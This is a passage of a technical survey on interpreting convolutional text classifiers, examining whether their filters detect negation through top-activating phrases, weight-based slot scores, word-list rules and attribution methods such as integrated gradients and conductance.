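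The same mechanism could affect text CNNs. If training has moved the embeddings of "not", "never" and "n't" close together, even a filter with random weights may rank all three highly, and its top phrases would then make it look like a negation filter. Neither Kalchbrenner et al. nor Na et al. compared their units with random filters on the same embeddings. The 82% rate applies to whole sentences in BERT, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with seven-word phrases.

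BERT's neurons also carried some information about "not" that lists of their top sentences would not reveal. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted the words in each group. The frequency of "not" rose or fell steadily from group to group for 77 of the 768 neurons, about a tenth.

Moderate activations matter in a text CNN because max-pooling often selects them. The top phrases of filter A with the constant −1 would all contain a negation, but the filter still passes on a score of 1 for a review that contains only "very good". Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that a unit may even represent different concepts at different activation levels.

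### Descriptions written by language models

Large language models have too many units for people to read the top-activating texts for each one. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 these texts for 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and had it write a description of each neuron. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on further texts, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Fewer than 1% of the descriptions scored 0.8 or higher.

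Even the best descriptions were often wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its description. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The original scores did not reflect such errors because they were based on ten texts per neuron, five top-activating and five random. Five random texts are unlikely to include the rare phrase that contradicts a description.

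Showing raters only the top texts is an even weaker test. Suppose a collection has 1,000 phrases with a negation cue and a unit responds only to the 100 that contain "n't". All of its top phrases contain a cue, so raters will accept the label "negation", although it is wrong for the other 900. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* whether 18 scoring methods can detect labels that are too broad. They randomly doubled the number of inputs marked as examples of the correct concept, which should lower the score. With the method that considers only highly activating inputs, the score did not fall for any neuron. Correlation over a representative sample passed this test, but failed when half of the sample came from the most highly activating inputs.

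By this standard, the five phrases from 2014 show that the detector responds strongly to some phrases with "not", "no" or "n't". Showing that it detects negation in general would require a sample of ordinary phrases with "never", "nothing" and other negation cues, including phrases that don't activate it.

Recent work applies automated descriptions mainly to the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. These descriptions can still be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature whose published description was "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit this description did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly finds that a feature that appears to represent a concept can be responding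 to particular words in particular contexts.

Descriptions can also be too abstract to mention spelling. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) list the omission of a shared word part or affix as a separate type of failure. Such omissions would matter for cues such as "n't" and the "im" in "imprecise". They also warn that language models now both write and grade the descriptions, with no independent record of the right answer. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to describe neurons with more than one meaning. It still scores the descriptions by the correlation between predicted and true activations, but on held-out texts.

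Random controls are still informative for these newer methods. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders with some weights frozen at or near random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A language model can therefore describe a feature well enough to predict its activation even when training has barely shaped the feature.

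Even an accurate description of a unit covers only the inputs that activate it. Huang and colleagues also took neurons whose descriptions matched a concept, such as verbs or locations, and replaced their activations with those from another text. On most tasks, this changed the model's answers about as much as doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. Finding out whether a "not" filter influences a classification likewise requires measuring the filter's effect on the output.

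## Filters identified by reading their weights

In a one-layer network, a filter's weights determine its score for every possible phrase. Researchers can therefore calculate how the filter responds to phrases that never reach the top of a ranked list, including phrases whose scores a negation cue suppresses. Jacovi and colleagues used this method in 2018 to examine networks of Kim's design. In one trained on product reviews, they found a filter that responds to praise but is suppressed by "not".

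They trained on three collections of reviews: MR, Elec and Yelp Review Polarity. Their networks are much smaller than Kim's. Each embedding has 50 numbers instead of 300 and starts from a GloVe vector, which, like a word2vec vector, reflects the contexts in which the word occurs. Training then adjusts the embeddings. The networks use 10 or 50 filters, each covering two, three or four words. Having so few filters makes it practical to study each one, but each filter also has to serve more purposes, so findings about filters with mixed roles may not carry over to a network with 300 filters.

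### Thresholds and purity

Max-pooling passes on a score from every filter for every text, even if nothing in the text resembles what the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram "accidental" if pooling kept it only because nothing else scored higher, and "deliberate" if its score is high enough to be informative. They separate the two by giving each filter a class and a threshold.

A filter's class is the one to which the output layer gives its score the larger weight. To find the threshold, Jacovi and colleagues run the network on many texts and record the filter's pooled score $p$ for each, along with the class that the network predicts. The purity of a candidate threshold $t$ is

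$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{number of texts with } p \ge t \text{ and prediction = filter's class}}{\text{number of texts with } p \ge t}.$$

The filter's threshold is the lowest $t$ with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a positive filter has pooled scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on five reviews, and the network classifies the first three as positive and the other two as negative. Four reviews score at least 2, and three of them match the filter's class, so the purity at $t = 2$ is 0.75. At $t = 1$ it falls to 0.6, so the threshold is 2. This threshold is separate from the cut-off that the constant $b$ sets.

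In the test on MR, these thresholds removed about 44% of the pooled scores without lowering accuracy. The share varied widely between filters. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores, so it had contributed almost nothing useful to the network's classification of reviews.

Purity measures how well a filter's score agrees with the prediction. The score can agree even if the filter had little influence on the prediction, because other filters responded to the same opinion. Jacovi and colleagues note that in a network with more filters, each filter's class agrees less often with the final decision, so the same purity requirement discards more. A filter for "not bad" could fail the requirement just because reviewers often write "not bad" in mixed reviews.

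### One filter, several patterns

For each filter in an Elec network, Jacovi and colleagues compared the highest score of any n-gram in the reviews with the highest score that any combination of words could reach. The highest score in the reviews was 30% lower on average. For example, one filter's top n-gram was "simply would not", which scored 5.75. The best words for its three slots were "chapters", "avoid" and "impossible", which would score 8.44 together, but that phrase doesn't appear in the reviews.

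Some of these top words are noise. In another filter, "crt" has one of the highest scores in slot 1. It rarely or never appears there next to words that score highly in the other slots, so training did not correct its score. A slot's top words can therefore suggest a pattern that the filter never detects in practice.

Real top n-grams almost always have a low score in at least one slot, and noise doesn't explain why. A filter may detect several patterns, each of which relies on different slots. To test this, Jacovi and colleagues took the n-grams that scored above a filter's threshold, described each by its list of slot scores, and grouped similar lists with mean shift, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups in advance. A positive filter from the Yelp network yielded two groups.

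| n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 1 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | 1 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 2 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 2 |

Group 1 contains 83% of the n-grams and consists mainly of intensified praise, with the highest score in the last slot. Group 2 contains phrases that begin with "go wrong", and its scores come from the first two slots. "Go wrong" fits a positive filter because in the Yelp reviews it overwhelmingly follows "can't" or "won't", as in "you can't go wrong".

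The negation in these phrases is outside the window that activates the filter. In "you can't go wrong when", the filter scores the window "go wrong when", which starts after "n't". The previous window, "n't go wrong", has "n't" in slot 1, and Jacovi and colleagues report that n-grams with "not" or "n't" in that slot don't pass this filter's threshold. The filter has learned to treat "go wrong" as praise because of a negation it does not detect. It would give "go wrong when" the same score in "things go wrong when", where nothing is negated.

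A single label would not describe this filter accurately, and the number of patterns found depends on the clustering algorithm. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg warn on the page for their code that clustering is "not an exact science".

### Negative n-grams

A slot's scores may also be low because the slot serves to exclude words. A determiner or a comma in slot 1 adds little to the score, but "not" in the same position might subtract a lot. To find such cases, Jacovi and colleagues searched for n-grams that score below the filter's threshold but differ by only one word from one of its top n-grams. They call these "negative n-grams". The table shows some for one filter in an Elec network.

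| n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is probably good | 2.30 | −1.66 | 2.80 | 3.44 |
| is no good | 2.30 | −1.88 | 2.80 | 3.22 |
| is only good | 2.30 | −2.82 | 2.80 | 2.28 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| am very satisfied | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| am not satisfied | 2.01 | −3.40 | 5.09 | 3.69 |
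| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

Replacing "surprisingly" with "not" lowers the total from 2.3 + 4.32 + 2.8 = 9.42 to 2.3 − 3.4 + 2.8 = 1.7. Losing "surprisingly" accounts for 4.32 of the 7.72 drop and adding "not" for 3.4, so the missing intensifier matters more than the negation. A fairer comparison for "not" is a neutral word with a slot score of zero, which would give a total of 5.1.

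Jacovi and colleagues separate the two effects by leaving out the negative slot score and checking whether the remaining slots would pass the threshold by themselves. If they would, the negative score blocks the n-gram. All the n-grams they list as negative are below the threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 4.66. The words other than "not" total 7.26 in "not very satisfied" and 7.1 in "am not satisfied", but only 5.1 in "is not good". If the threshold is above 5.1, the filter would also ignore "is good" with any neutral word in place of "not", so the "not" would be redundant there.

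The score of "not" is strongly negative in every slot: −2.6 in slot 1, −3.4 in slot 2 and −2.49 in slot 3. "Not very good" therefore totals −2.6 + 2.17 + 2.8 = 2.37, well below the threshold, so this filter avoids the error of the invented filter B, which missed the negation in that phrase.

Adding up penalties works poorly when one word changes the effect of another. "Not only good" usually introduces further praise, but the filter subtracts for both "not" and "only", so the phrase totals −2.6 − 2.82 + 2.8 = −2.62, far lower than the total for "is not good".

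Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often suppress negated phrases, but they print the scores for only one filter and give no count, so it is unclear how common such filters are. Their published code doesn't include the search for negative n-grams, so anyone who wants a count has to reimplement it.

### Negation or weakened praise

The words "not" (−3.4), "only" (−2.82), "no" (−1.88) and "probably" (−1.66) in slot 2 of this filter all weaken praise, but their weights suggest that the slot does not encode negation. If it did, the negation cues "not" and "no" should stand apart from the other two words. Instead, "only" falls between the two cues, and "probably" is closer to "no" than "not" or "only" is.

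Slot 3 provides similar evidence. There, "not" scores −2.49, which is among the scores of ordinary words of complaint such as "limited" (−2.8), "noisy" (−2.77) and "dissatisfied" (−1.9). The filter handles "not" in that position much as it handles a negative adjective.

The table lists only the replacements that lower the score most, so it doesn't show how neutral words such as "also" would score in slot 2. "No" may have a milder score because it often appears in praise for electronics, as in "no problems". A better test would compare the slot scores of a full list of negation cues with those of equally common words that weaken praise without negating it, and those of neutral words.

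*Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and Lu, 2023) also gives a theoretical reason to expect "not" to become just another negative word. The paper analyses how training changes the scores of words and phrases in the limit of infinitely many filters. Its convolutional network adds up the filter outputs over all windows instead of keeping the maximum. With suitable starting weights, the change in a window's score is then mainly a sum of separate contributions from its words. Each contribution depends on how often the word occurs in positive and in negative training texts.

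In the phrases of SST, "not" occurs 2,086 times in negative examples and 813 times in positive ones, so it acquires a negative score. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of this score in trained networks with a width of 64 by placing "not" before positive and negative adjectives. It correctly weakened the positive adjectives but made the negative ones more negative, so these networks score "not terrible" as more negative than "terrible". A model that multiplies the representations of neighbouring words handled the negative adjectives correctly, which is consistent with the advantage of products over sums.

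This doesn't prove that networks with max-pooling behave the same way. Sun and colleagues' convolutional network was also weak. After training on the phrases, it reached 79.2% accuracy on the SST test sentences, eight points below Kim's. But their result shows what to look for. If "not" is just a negative word, it should lower the scores of filters for praise and raise the scores of filters for criticism. If the network reverses polarity, "not" should suppress some filters for criticism, as it did filter C in the invented example with "bad".

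### Filters that respond to negated phrases

Jacovi and colleagues also trained a network with only ten filters on Elec and printed the window of words that gave each filter its highest score in two reviews. One review complains about a product that "was not loud at all" and whose lights "didn't work". For four of the filters that favour the negative class, that window contained a negation cue.

| n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total | Share from the cue |
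|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did n't work | 1.21 | 0.97 | 2.65 | 4.83 | 20% |
| was not loud | −0.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 3.04 | 94% |
| sucked was not | 0.98 | 0.59 | 1.32 | 2.89 | 46% |
| lights did n't | −0.33 | 1.12 | 1.63 | 2.42 | 67% |

The cue has a positive slot score in all four filters, as predicted by the simple account, in which "not" counts as a negative word wherever it occurs. The filters differ in how much they depend on the cue. More than half of the score for "did n't work" comes from "work" in the last slot, although the filter that picked it looks like a detector for that complaint. The filter that picked "was not loud" depends almost entirely on the cue. Judging by the words that Jacovi and colleagues highlight in the review, "did n't work" passed its filter's threshold and "was not loud" did not, so the filter that depends most on the cue may have had no useful effect on this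 review.

The filter whose top n-gram is "simply would not" is similarly broad. "Not" adds 2.3 in the filter's third slot, but "impossible" would add 3.06. The slot seems to cover things that cannot or will not happen, with or without a negation cue in the sentence.

Another network trained on Elec has more varied filters. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, used 50 filters each of widths 1, 2 and 3 and traced each pooled score back to its n-gram. In one mixed review, the scores of three filters that counted against the product came from "will not connect", "will not" and "is not". The first two phrases overlap, and Zhao and colleagues report that such duplication is common in convolutional networks. In another review, the score of the "will not" filter came from "would be", so this filter may respond to auxiliary verbs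 more than to negation. It resembles the unit that Na and colleagues aligned with "should", "would", "not" and "can".

Filter 86 in this network is the best candidate for a "not bad" filter. In a positive review it picked "no problems", and no other filter contributed as much to the positive prediction. The reviewer also mentions having "experienced some problems" and getting a replacement with "no questions asked". Since max-pooling chose "no problems" over these phrases, the filter must score "no" above "some" in slot 1 and "problems" above "questions" in slot 2, so it responds to both the negation cue and the noun.

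In that filter, "no" supports the positive class, which would be impossible if the network treated every negation cue as a negative word. The evidence is thin, though. In the mixed review, filter 86 selected "never disconnect", which also negates a problem, but its contribution was slightly negative. Because the output layer is a weighted sum and Zhao and colleagues measured contributions relative to average scores, the change of sign suggests that "never disconnect" scored below the filter's average and was selected by accident.

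Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained a similar network on 20,000 Yelp reviews and reduced the layers after pooling to a single weighted sum. The simplified network was about 91% accurate. They ranked the filters by their weights in that sum. In the five reviews that the network rated most negative, the filter with the largest weight towards the negative class selected "not impressed", "not happy", "not offer", "it medium" and "no interest".

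The filter that ranked first for negative opinions appears to be a negation filter, because four of its five examples begin with a negation cue. However, the words after the cue have little in common, and "not offer" expresses no opinion by itself, which suggests that the filter responds mainly to the cue. All five examples also come from extremely negative reviews, where "not bad" would rarely occur. A large output weight is not a reliable sign of a filter's importance, because it can compensate for low pooled scores.

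In another review from the same study, two filters chose a window that excluded the negation. The filters' overlapping choices indicate that the reviewer described the food with the words "okay not terrible but nothing". One negative filter picked "okay not terrible" despite the "not". Two others picked "terrible but nothing", which starts one word after "not", so their slot scores for "not" could not affect that window's score. The network still classified the review correctly, since it was negative overall.

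### Filters rewritten as word lists

If filters mostly add up the effects of separate words, a list of words should be able to replace them. Libovický (2019) tested this on long IMDB film reviews in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*. The first network had only filters of width 1, and each later network added the next width, up to 5, with 500 filters of each width.

Libovický found the words with the highest slot scores for each slot of each filter. A filter of width 1 becomes a single list, such as "perfect", "brilliant" and "innocent". Wider filters have two versions. The "and" version requires a word from each slot's list, in order, and the "or" version accepts a word from any of the lists. Each filter then counts as present or absent in a review, and its output weight determines whether it is positive or negative. The review gets the class with more filters present. As an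 alternative, Libovický trained a new linear classifier on the same present-or-absent features.

| Filter widths | Original network | "And" rules | "Or" rules | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 1–2 | 85.9% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| 1–3 | 87.2% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| 1–4 | 87.7% | 81.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 85.9% |

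The "and" and "or" rules treat wide filters very differently but have almost the same accuracy. Libovický concludes that the width-1 filters matter most and that neither version describes the wider filters correctly. For example, the lists for one width-3 filter begin with "yawn" for slot 1, "disappointing" for slot 2 and "heather" for slot 3, followed by words such as "incoherent", "appalled" and "boredom". Hardly anyone would write three of these words in a row, so the slots seem to hold alternative signs of a bad review rather than the parts of a phrase.

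Much of the accuracy does not require composition, the combining of word meanings within a phrase. Lists of single words classify 83.0% of the reviews correctly, and a linear classifier based on these lists reaches 86.2%. About 60% of the extracted words appear in a standard lexicon of opinion words, and the sign of the filter's output weight agrees with the lexicon for more than 99% of those.

However, the word lists leave out something in the wider filters that improves classification. As Libovický added wider filters, the original network gained 4.4 points, while the linear classifier on extracted features gained nothing. With all five widths, the classifier was 1.9 points behind the network. The missing information could include negation.

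Listing a filter's highest-scoring words would miss the kind of negation that Jacovi and colleagues found. The list for their Elec filter would include "surprisingly" and "satisfied" but leave out "not", which has one of the lowest scores. The resulting "or" rule would count "not satisfied" as praise. Libovický also reports that the share of function words, which include "not" and "no", falls as filters get wider, and takes this as a sign that wide filters are unlikely to capture complex phrases. That argument is weakened because the count excludes words that lower a filter's score.

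Shuffling a filter's slots gives another estimate of how much word order matters. In *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, Marzban and Crick trained a two-layer network on IMDB reviews, shuffled the slots within each first-layer filter, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.4%. Shuffling slots across all the filters reduced accuracy to 78.5%, and replacing the first layer with random weights reduced it to 67.9%. The words that the slots respond to therefore mattered more than the order of the slots within a filter.

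Marzban and Crick also ranked words by summing their slot scores over all the filters. A network trained on only the top 5% of the vocabulary reached 84.4%, compared with 85.3% for the full vocabulary and 64.3% for a random 5%. Neither experiment tests negation, because Marzban and Crick removed stop words (very common words that usually carry little meaning) before training, and the English stop-word list in the toolkit they used includes "no" and "not". The ranking would probably have undervalued these cues anyway, since a word that raises some filters and lowers others can have a sum near zero. The results do show that a classifier can reach about 85% on film reviews with little or no access to the main negation cues.

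All of these readings assume that each word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, which isn't true when the filters operate on the output of a Transformer encoder. In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) applied filters to BERT embeddings to find phrases that affect how people or institutions respond to a text, such as phrases that lead to censorship of social media posts. In BERT, the vector for "good" also depends on the surrounding words, so it differs between "not good" and "very good". A filter of width 1 could therefore respond to negated praise without covering the "not". Ayers and colleagues warn that a phrase's embeddings contain more information than its own words, and that a reader who consults the rest of the text can't confirm that BERT encoded the same context.

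## Filters identified by their contribution to a prediction

A filter's weights determine which phrases it responds to, but not how much its response matters to a particular classification. Attribution methods measure this by dividing a prediction into contributions from parts of the network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced one such method, conductance, and used it to look for filters that handle "not good" and "not bad". Conductance extends integrated gradients, an earlier method that divides a prediction among the inputs.

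### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a network's output changes when one input number changes slightly. It fails as a measure of importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

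Their method compares the actual input $x$ with an uninformative baseline $x'$ and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two. If $F$ is the network's output, the contribution of the $i$-th input number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The contribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output.

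The contributions of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line, and checking completeness shows whether there are enough points.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every embedding is zero, although no real sentence has such embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. A word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the numbers in its embedding. They tested this on a network of Kim's design that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The network sensibly used "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but it also used the irrelevant word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

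Integrated gradients can give odd results when an output depends on a combination of inputs, as in detecting "not good". The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is a simple model of a unit that responds only when two inputs are both present. If the baseline is zero, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the method assigns the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective and acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

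They also argued that a few reasonable requirements, such as completeness, leave only methods that integrate gradients along a path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identified a gap in this argument. It relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where costs never fall as demands rise, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. The argument works if we also require that no input receives a negative contribution when no input lowers the output on the way from the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four sets of requirements that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

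### From words to filters

An input number affects the output of a text CNN only through the filters. By the chain rule of calculus, its gradient is therefore a sum with one term for each of the filter outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_1} \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_i} + \dots + \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_m} \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i} .$$

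Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients and keeping only the term for one filter $y$ gives the conductance of that filter for input $i$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \, (x_i - x_i') \, d\alpha .$$

Both gradients are the values at the point $\alpha$ on the line. The filter's total conductance is the sum over all inputs:

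$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}^y_i(x) .$$

The terms for all the filters in a layer sum to the integrated gradients, so the filters' total conductances also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the output is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 for a review, the conductances sum to 0.8, though some can be negative.

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the advantage over simpler measures with a network that computes $y = 2x$ and then caps the result at 1. They print the second step as $\max(y, 1)$, but the example only works with $z = \min(y, 1)$. For $x = 1$, $y$ is 2 and $z$ is 1. A small change in $y$ has no effect on $z$, so the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the activation. On the line from the baseline 0, however, $y$ equals $2\alpha$ and stays below the cap until $\alpha = 0.5$. The conductance of $y$ is therefore

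$$1 \times \int_0^{0.5} 1 \cdot 2 \, d\alpha = 1 ,$$

which is the full change in $z$.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula for the total. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes along the line. Multiplying it by $\partial y / \partial x_i$ and summing over the inputs gives the rate at which $y$ changes, so

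$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\Big|_{k} \left( y^{(k)} - y^{(k-1)} \right).$$

Here $y^{(k)}$ is the filter's output at the $k$-th of $n$ points on the line. At each step, a program multiplies the change in the filter's output by the filter's effect on the prediction at that point. This is much faster than the original calculation, which scaled so poorly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited part of their image work to 100 pictures.

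The filter's output has to follow the path that the changing inputs produce, which may not be a straight line. In the conference version of the paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) give an example of the error that using a straight line can cause. Suppose a network computes $x_1 x_2$ from two hidden units that hold $x_1^2$ and $x_2$, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits each input with 1/2. Each hidden unit depends on only one input, so it should get the same credit as that input. Conductance gives each unit 1/2, but a straight line between the hidden values would give them 1/3 and 2/3 (the paper prints 2/3 for the first).

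The simplified formula only gives a filter's total, not the part due to particular words. For a negation filter, the contribution through "not" and "good" matters more than the total. Lundstrom and colleagues calculate such partial contributions by restricting the sum over inputs to a chosen set $S$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y_S(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} (x_i - x_i')\, d\alpha .$$

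They also give a fast approximation, which they tested on an image classifier with a picture of two traffic lights. They ranked the units of one layer by their contribution through the light on the right, then switched off the top 1%. The classifier's confidence barely changed, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the input attributions moved to the light on the left. When they ranked the units by total conductance instead, the attributions scattered over the picture.

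### Word contributions in a one-layer network

In a network with one layer of filters and a zero baseline, the words' shares of a filter's conductance follow directly from its slot scores. At the point $\alpha$ on the line, every embedding is $\alpha$ times its final value, so the slot scores of every window are also $\alpha$ times theirs. The same window therefore has the highest score all along the line. If its slot scores sum to $T$, the filter's output is $\max(0, \alpha T + b)$. While the output is above zero, the word in slot $j$ accounts for a fraction

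$$\frac{s_j(w_j)}{T}$$

of every change in it, whatever the later layers do. Words outside the winning window get nothing.

The invented filters of width 2 from the earlier sections illustrate this with "this is not good". The table assumes that each filter's output has a weight of 1 in the prediction.

| Filter | Conductance through "not" | Conductance through "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects "not good" (filter A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
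| Detects "not" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Detects "good", ignores "not" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Detects "good" unless "not" precedes it (filter B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three filters all have high conductance through the words "not good" taken together, although only one of them detects the phrase. An ordinary filter for praise would also have high conductance through these words. To distinguish a filter that detects the phrase from one that detects praise, a researcher has to look at each word's contribution separately.

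Filter B has zero conductance because "not" keeps its output at zero. A search for high conductance therefore misses filters that a negation suppresses, such as the one Jacovi and colleagues found from its weights. They would show up with a different baseline. If the baseline is "very good" instead of zeros, B's output falls from 2 to 0 as "very" turns into "not", and its conductance is −2. The definition of conductance allows any baseline, but Dhamdhere and colleagues describe only the zero embedding as a baseline for text.

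### Comparison with switching filters off

The sentiment network in the 2018 paper is a variant of Kim's. It uses 50-dimensional embeddings and has 64 filters of each width from 3 to 6. After max-pooling, the 256 filter scores go into a layer of 10 units. The last layer has separate outputs for positive and negative sentiment. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained the network on reviews, which they do not describe further, and analysed it on sentences from SST.

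They compared conductance with ablation, in which they switched off one filter at a time and recorded the change in the output. For each of 100 random SST sentences, they calculated the correlation between the 256 filters' ablation effects and each of four measures of importance. The table shows the average correlations and the results of a similar test on an image classifier.

| Measure | Calculation | Sentiment network | Image network |
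|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $y$ | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times activation | $y \cdot \partial F / \partial y$ at the actual input | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Internal influence | average of $\partial F / \partial y$ along the line | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Conductance | $\partial F / \partial y$ times the change in $y$, summed along the line | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Activation is a poor measure of a filter's contribution to a prediction because a filter's output is never negative, while its effect on the prediction can be. Lists of top phrases can therefore mislead, since a strongly activated filter may raise a class's score, lower it, or barely change it.

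Gradient times activation agrees with ablation better than conductance does. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this partly an artefact, because switching off one filter is close to measuring a gradient, so the test favours a measure that uses the gradient at the same point. The agreement also depends on the design of the network. If the output were a weighted sum of the pooled scores, as it is in Kim's network before the softmax, a filter with weight $u$ and output $y$ would have an ablation effect of exactly $uy$. Gradient times activation would also be $uy$, as would conductance if the filter's output were zero at the baseline. The measures can differ in the sentiment network mainly because of the 10-unit layer and whatever follows it. A correlation of 0.99 suggests that these layers behave almost like a weighted sum when only one filter changes.

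Internal influence, a measure by Datta and colleagues, correlates negatively with ablation on text. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that it leaves out two scaling factors of conductance, one of which is the embedding, and that the embeddings in this network consist mostly of negative numbers. This explanation is puzzling because, in Shrikumar and colleagues' form of the equation, internal influence leaves out only the filter's own change along the line. A filter that starts at zero and has no negative outputs can only rise, and leaving out a positive factor should not reverse the sign. The result may therefore depend on a detail of the network that Dhamdhere and colleagues do not mention.

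Conductance has a clearer advantage when filters duplicate each other. Suppose two filters each output 1 for "not good", and a later unit adds the outputs and caps the sum at 1. Switching off either filter alone leaves the later unit's output at 1, so each filter has an ablation effect of zero, and gradient times activation is also zero. Conductance assigns 0.5 to each, which reflects that they produce the output together. High conductance alone therefore does not show that the prediction depends on a filter.

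Redundancy among filters is a practical concern. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that a relatively large number of filters influence the prediction for each sentence, with effects that partly cancel. In the image classifier, by contrast, switching off an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the predicted label, but they give no such figure for text.

Conductance has also done no better than gradients in tests that switch off many units at once. Shrikumar and colleagues disabled 10% of the units in each of two layers of a digit classifier and compared the actual change in the output with the change each method predicted. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.3 for the gradient times the unit's difference from its baseline value, and 145.7 for a faster method called DeepLIFT. They caution that the simple gradient method could do much worse in a network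 with more saturation.

The 2019 version omits the ablation correlations and uses a different test. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained a network, similar to the sentiment classifier, to sort questions into five answer types. They selected a few filters with each measure and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone.

| Selection by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 54.2% | 84.9% | 92.1% |
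| Gradient times activation | 73.2% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Internal influence | 80.6% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Conductance | 86.6% | 91.5% | 93.6% |

Conductance finds the most useful filters fastest, but with 20 filters it leads activation by only nine of the 566 test questions. The result supports using conductance to choose which filters to examine. The comparison does not test whether a person can correctly describe what those filters do.

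### Filters for one polarity

Before looking for negation, Dhamdhere and colleagues plotted the sign of every filter's conductance for about 4,000 SST sentences, treating values within 0.01 of zero as neutral. They found that almost all filters were either positive or negative throughout, and describe this as a division of labour between filters for positive and negative sentiment.

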